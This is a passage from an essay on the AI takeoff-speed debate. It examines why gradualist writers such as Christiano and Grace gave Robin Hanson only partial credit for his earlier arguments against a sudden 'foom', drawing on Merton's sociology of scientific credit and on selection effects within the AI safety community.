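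Cunningham and colleagues name Hanson in a list of ten relevant works, which includes his 2008 magazine article on the economics of the singularity and Christiano's 2018 essay. They don't say what he argued, so the credit falls short of the third level. They trace the economics of self-improvement to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and two co-authors and to Davidson's report. Those are reasonable starting points for models of AI doing research, because Hanson's growth paper fitted past output and didn't model research by AI. Chan and colleagues don't name Hanson in their text or in their 92 references, but they don't cite Yudkowsky or Christiano either, so we can infer little about how they regard him.

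### Smooth progress and short lags

So far, the gradualists have mostly been right about the shape of progress. Chan and colleagues cite figures from METR, a group that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Two years at the newer pace bring eight doublings, which would have taken four years and eight months at the older pace, so AI is two years and eight months ahead of its earlier trend. This is a clear acceleration, but the lead is well short of the ten years AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity, and it didn't come from a single step.

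Tillman (2026) thinks that test-time scaling, in which a model uses more computation to work through a problem, likely sped up AI progress in general. That would be a bigger advance from one technique than Hanson had led people to expect. But rivals copied it quickly. OpenAI introduced a model of this kind in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own the following January.

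Belief in a gradual takeoff no longer implies much about its timing, or much optimism about its risks. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, titled its November 2026 forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff and quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

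It is much less clear whether takeoff will be broad, as Hanson expected, than whether it will be smooth. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The lag might shrink if followers could use equally good AI to catch up. But companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of the automation of research could happen where outsiders can't see it.

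## Why credit was partial, and what that says about dissent

Some gradualists credited Hanson, while others often presented much the same idea without crediting him. Garfinkel praised his early critiques in 2020, and Alexander treated him as Christiano's predecessor in 2022. But Grace's page, the opening of Christiano's essay, and Martin's account of the 2008 position all leave him out. Six explanations seem plausible. Several could be true together, but they predict different patterns of omission.

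| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Independent derivation | The later arguments have different steps and don't use Hanson's examples |
| Familiarity | Writers cite Hanson at first, then stop once everyone accepts the idea |
| Loose citation habits | Blog posts leave out everybody, while formal papers name Hanson |
| Poor authority | Writers avoid Hanson's name because of his other forecasts |
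| Withdrawal | Omissions become more common after Hanson stops taking part |
| Insider approval | Critics who share the worry about AI get credit more readily than Hanson does |

### Independent derivation

The sociologist Robert Merton studied how scientists come to make the same discovery and how they divide the credit. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people working separately found much the same thing, sometimes at nearly the same time and sometimes years apart, with the later person unaware of the earlier work. He thought such discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He even proposed, in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are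 in principle like this, so the case that needs explaining is a discovery only one person makes.

Doubts about foom fit this description well. Hall, Hanson, More and Sullivan had all expressed such doubts before 2008, for partly different reasons. Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI will probably come first. It has steps that Hanson's argument lacks, as we would expect if Christiano derived it independently.

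But Christiano knew about Hanson's argument. Within days of publishing his essay, he was on LessWrong discussing Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, and Grace had written for Hanson's blog. The essay's opening also contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration that is more widely distributed. This contrast concerns where progress happens as well as how fast, which is very close to what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. So independent derivation can explain why Christiano didn't treat Hanson as his source, but not why he linked to Yudkowsky's side of the debate without naming Hanson.

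A reference can be useful even when an author owes nothing to the earlier work. Merton pointed out in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* that references both give earlier authors recognition and lead readers to work they may not have known about. A reference to Hanson in Christiano's essay could have led readers to his work on leaks and common standards, which the essay lacked.

### Familiarity

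In the same essay, Merton describes "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so much a part of accepted knowledge that people stop naming its source. He thought many of these cases only look like failures to give credit, because the references, though tacit, are "evident to knowing peers". Grace's use of "local takeoff" and "AI Foom" is a good example of a tacit reference, though a newcomer would not have recognized it.

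Full obliteration requires an idea that people no longer dispute. By 2018 the dispute over gradual takeoff had become familiar, but the gradualist side hadn't won. Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the forum version of his essay, that "Lots of people in the AI safety community have strongly opposing views".

The order of events also doesn't fit the idea that Hanson's name disappeared through success. If it had, gradualists should have cited him often at first and less as their view spread. The main texts show roughly the opposite pattern, with several omissions between 2018 and 2020 and much more explicit comparisons in 2021 and 2022. These are only a handful of texts, and a proper test would need a systematic count. Morgan (2021) attempted something similar, using citation analysis to examine Merton's claim that obliteration explained why people had been slow to appreciate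 his own early work on focus groups.

A count of how often Hanson was credited would have to include more than formal references. Northeastern University's *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* summarizes research on texts that clearly credit a discovery without citing the publication it came from. The more people discuss a discovery, the less of its influence shows up in citation counts. For takeoff, someone would have to search blog posts and comments for Hanson's name and for words such as "lumpy". Until someone does, a warning in *This Week’s Citation Classic* applies. Appealing to obliteration (when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source) without knowing how common it is "only succeeds in explaining one unknown by another".

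### Loose citation habits

Informal publishing explains much of why credit was partial. Christiano says he copied the short forum version from Facebook, and Grace had remarked that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. People rarely record who said what in a conversation.

But most of these writers did name somebody, usually a person they worked with or had read recently. Christiano's forum post directs readers to AI Impacts "on the same topic", and Grace named Christiano. Adamczewski credited Garfinkel, who worked at the same institute, and Davidson thanked Shulman. This habit sometimes helped Hanson. Bostrom and Garfinkel, who both credited him, worked at the Oxford institute where he had been a research associate. But people who usually credited colleagues could also leave out Hanson, an economist in Virginia, without intending to.

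Writers also tend to name the people they disagree with. Christiano linked to Yudkowsky because he was answering him, and Martin quoted Yudkowsky as the main representative of the old view. Yudkowsky in turn said more about Hanson's arguments than most gradualists did. Christiano discussed Hanson in detail after a reader asked how their views differed. An ally who made a similar argument ten years earlier is easier to leave out than an opponent, because a writer can make the new argument without mentioning him. This probably explains much of why gradualists named Yudkowsky more often than Hanson.

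The formality of a work matters less than one might expect to whether it credits Hanson. Bostrom's book and Roodman's paper cite him, but both needed his work on growth. Chan and colleagues list 92 references, none of them to Hanson. Martin's essay is a blog post that names many people but not Hanson, so its format can't explain the omission.

### Reputation and withdrawal

Hanson's other views may have made him less useful to cite. Christiano wrote that Hanson's many detailed claims distracted from the strongest part of the argument. Alexander gave a similar reason for the handover from Hanson to Christiano, writing that machine learning had outpaced brain uploading. A gradualist who named Hanson in 2018 might have had to explain that the case for gradual takeoff didn't depend on emulations or Cyc.

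If people had generally considered Hanson a poor authority, though, they would probably also have stopped reading and answering him. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* highly recommends the interview, then disagrees with "almost all of it". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to his 2023 essay from someone in Yudkowsky's camp, expresses "huge respect" for his rationality but finds his arguments ineffective. These posts show that someone could reject nearly everything Hanson said about AI risk and still think others should hear it. They can't show what the average reader thought, because people who thought little of Hanson would have had less reason to reply.

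Hanson was still active in the debate during the omissions of 2018 to 2020, so the idea that he had withdrawn explains them poorly. He published his essay on foom in August 2017, six months before Christiano's. In 2019 he responded to Drexler and Christiano, and AI Impacts published its interview with him that November. By 2022, when he complained that others no longer engaged with him, Yudkowsky and Alexander were naming him more explicitly than before.

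Hanson's absence from the newer literature explains that complaint better than it explains missing citations. People can't easily answer someone who hasn't said which of their arguments he rejects, but they can cite him without his help. Martin, for example, quoted posts that Yudkowsky had written twelve years earlier.

### Did an insider have to make the argument?

The best support for the insider explanation is Garfinkel's recollection that Christiano's essay had shifted opinion even though someone could have written it in the mid-2000s. If an argument persuades people only after a trusted colleague makes it, the colleague's standing may be part of the reason. Forum users also came to associate the case with its newer advocates. Questions on the Alignment Forum include *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* and *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds?*, though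 anyone who wants replies to a particular essay has to name its author.

Merton described a similar pattern among scientists. He called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. The geneticists Lewontin and Hubby published two joint papers back to back, with Hubby as senior author of one and Lewontin of the other. Other scientists cited Hubby's about 310 times and Lewontin's about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby thought this was because their audience, population geneticists, already knew Lewontin. Merton also admitted that his first paper on the Matthew effect relied so much on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a co-author.

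Alignment researchers knew Christiano as one of their own, so he could have gained an advantage over Hanson without anyone asking whether either man was worried about AI. To test whether the worry itself mattered, it helps to compare Hanson with other critics of the standard view:

| Critic | Thought AI risk deserved serious effort now | Form of the criticism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Yes | One page with an introduction | Shah says it moved him; Adamczewski names her |
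| Drexler | Yes | One long report | McCluskey, Shah and Hanson discuss it in detail |
| Garfinkel | Yes | A talk and an interview | Adamczewski credits him with many ideas |
| Dai | Yes | Scattered posts and comments | Little, by his own account |
| Hanson on growth | No | One paper | Bostrom cites it; Roodman acknowledges its influence |
| Hanson on foom | No | Many posts and half of a debate | Mixed |

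The first three rows fit the insider explanation, but Dai's doesn't. When he objected to the slide, he told Garfinkel that he was pessimistic about AI risk himself, so he shared the community's worry and still felt overlooked too. Sandberg had been at Hanson's 1998 discussion and later worked at Bostrom's institute, but the gradualists of 2018 don't seem to have credited him either.

Dai's criticisms and Hanson's case against foom were spread over many posts, while Grace and Drexler each published one text that people could link to. That difference predicts credit about as well as worry does. It also fits the two rows for Hanson, who got more credit for a single paper than for years of blog posts. Similarly, Garfinkel says Grace wrote good critiques more than a decade earlier, but Shah credited the post introducing her 2018 page.

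Hall is a partial exception. He argued against a self-improving takeoff in a book, *Beyond AI*, but later gradualists seem to have given him hardly any credit. Sharing the worry probably helped dissenters get credit, but it wasn't enough to secure it. With so few cases, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of worry, familiarity and format.

### Who stays to be counted

Insiders aren't a random sample of the people who have considered the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a LessWrong post, quotes Philip Trammell's model of how this can mislead them. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and only those who are persuaded choose to hear the next round. After a few rounds, most of the people who have studied the arguments in depth believe the claim, even if most people wouldn't have believed it after hearing everything.

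Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose the case for a claim has four steps, 80% of listeners accept each one, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Of 1,000 people, 800 accept the first step, 640 also accept the second, 512 the third and about 410 the last. Of the 512 who heard the whole case, 80% are convinced. If all 1,000 had heard it, only

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

would have accepted every step. Each skeptic also left over a step that four out of five people accept, so to most of those who remain, every individual skeptic seems to be making a mistake.

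In 2020, LessWrong users discussed Trammell's post in a thread on the epistemology of AI risk. In one passage they considered, Trammell wrote that among people who had really engaged with the arguments, a substantial majority, "maybe everyone but Hanson", believed that AI posed a serious existential risk. He was warning readers not to give that agreement too much weight. His wording also gave Hanson an odd kind of recognition, as the best-known person to have understood the case and still rejected it.

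Barnett disagreed with the count. He said he had engaged with the arguments and was still skeptical of the main ones, and he didn't think this was unusual among people working on the problem. He cited an image from around the time of *Superintelligence* suggesting that most people at the Future of Humanity Institute were fairly optimistic, and he thought researchers had become more so as they accepted continuous takeoff. He also mentioned the AI Impacts interviews with skeptical researchers, including Hanson. An issue of Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarizes four such conversations, including one with Shah himself, and reports that all four researchers were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities fairly unlikely.

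Trammell and Barnett were partly counting different things. Another participant pointed out that thinking humanity will probably survive is very different from thinking there is nothing to worry about. Garfinkel, who put the risk at no more than 1%, belongs in Trammell's majority if a "serious" risk means one worth working on, but perhaps not if it means one of 10%. Barnett later regretted using the word "optimism". He doubted the traditional sources of risk, but he was pessimistic in the sense that he expected future civilization to have very different values from his own.

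Trammell's model also has limits. One reader thought that if a false claim has enough arguments behind it, even the people who stay will eventually reach the weak arguments and give up. In the example, only about 12 of 1,000 people would still believe after 20 steps. A large community can survive a long series of independent tests only if its arguments are fairly good, or if the same people tend to find all of them appealing.

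*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* gives a real case in which selection might matter. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey. Believers may be more likely to choose that specialty, but some specialists may also have found good arguments, and the percentages alone can't distinguish these causes. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* makes a similar complaint about effective altruists who work on long-term risks, and adds that selection is especially dangerous there because so many of the arguments are qualitative.

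Selection could also make gradualism look more closely tied to worry about AI than it is. Suppose 100 people doubt foom, and 30 of them consider AI dangerous anyway. If those 30 go into AI safety and the other 70 work on other things, a newcomer to the field will meet only worried gradualists and may conclude that gradualists in general are worried. Hanson's view that takeoff will be gradual and most of the safety work can wait will then seem eccentric, even if most doubters outside the field share it. This could happen without anyone in the field treating dissent unfairly.

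In another forum discussion, a commenter played down the problem of selection because people had argued about AI risk for decades, and anyone could find the main arguments on both sides with a little searching. That is reasonable, but the search is easier when writers name the people who disagree, because a reader can look up Hanson's arguments more easily than those of unnamed "futurists."

### Two readings of the change

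A defender of the community can say it changed its mind for good reasons. Hanson had tied his doubts about foom to emulations and very long timelines, and Christiano found an argument that needed neither. Researchers kept the part of the gradual view they found convincing and explained why they rejected Hanson's advice to wait. Christiano answered him in 2019 and later conceded that fast takeoff had been a big reason to prepare early.

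The 2020 thread supports this defense. Barnett argued there that most of the useful AI safety work would happen once people were building the systems, which is close to Hanson's own advice. Others disagreed, because even a little early work might help or the problems might be too hard to solve in time, but they answered him seriously and at length. A community that tolerated gradualism only from people who favored urgent action would probably have treated Barnett differently.

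A critic can reply that Hanson had argued against foom since the 1990s, and that many researchers changed their views only when colleagues who shared their priorities did. Later discussions usually started from those colleagues' texts. In 2020, for example, Martin discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 position without naming Hanson. People did respond to Hanson's remaining disagreements, but usually after he had published or said something new. On this reading, the community accepted the argument it could use and treated the rest of Hanson's case as his own peculiar opinion.

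Barnett's comments support both readings. When he criticized Bostrom's book for concentrating on a single project gaining control of the world, he credited Hanson with having made the same criticism. Elsewhere in the thread he argued that recursive self-improvement is a very local form of something economies have done for thousands of years, and that it could become more local gradually. This resembles Hanson's comparison between one project's growth and the whole economy's, but Barnett didn't mention him there. A reader thanked Barnett and said the framing had really helped. Barnett plainly had no objection to naming Hanson, so the reader's thanks show how easily credit can move to the latest person to explain an idea.

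Changes in the field's membership make the two readings harder to tell apart. A researcher who gave up a belief in foom has some reason to say that Hanson was right, but a newcomer who never believed in it has nothing to take back. If many of the gradualists of 2018 were newcomers, as one participant in Garfinkel's discussion suggested, the lack of public concessions to Hanson is weak evidence of how willing people were to admit mistakes.

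Dates would be more informative. If opinion had already changed by the summer of 2017, as the same participant remembered, people didn't need Christiano's essay to persuade them, and the insider explanation is much weaker. But someone inside the community could have persuaded them in person. Emails, drafts and meeting notes from 2014 to 2018 could show which arguments changed people's minds and whether Hanson's name came up. These records would support the critic if researchers were discussing his arguments in private but leaving him out of what they published, and the defender if researchers had worked mostly from examples in machine learning and rarely thought about the 2008 debate.
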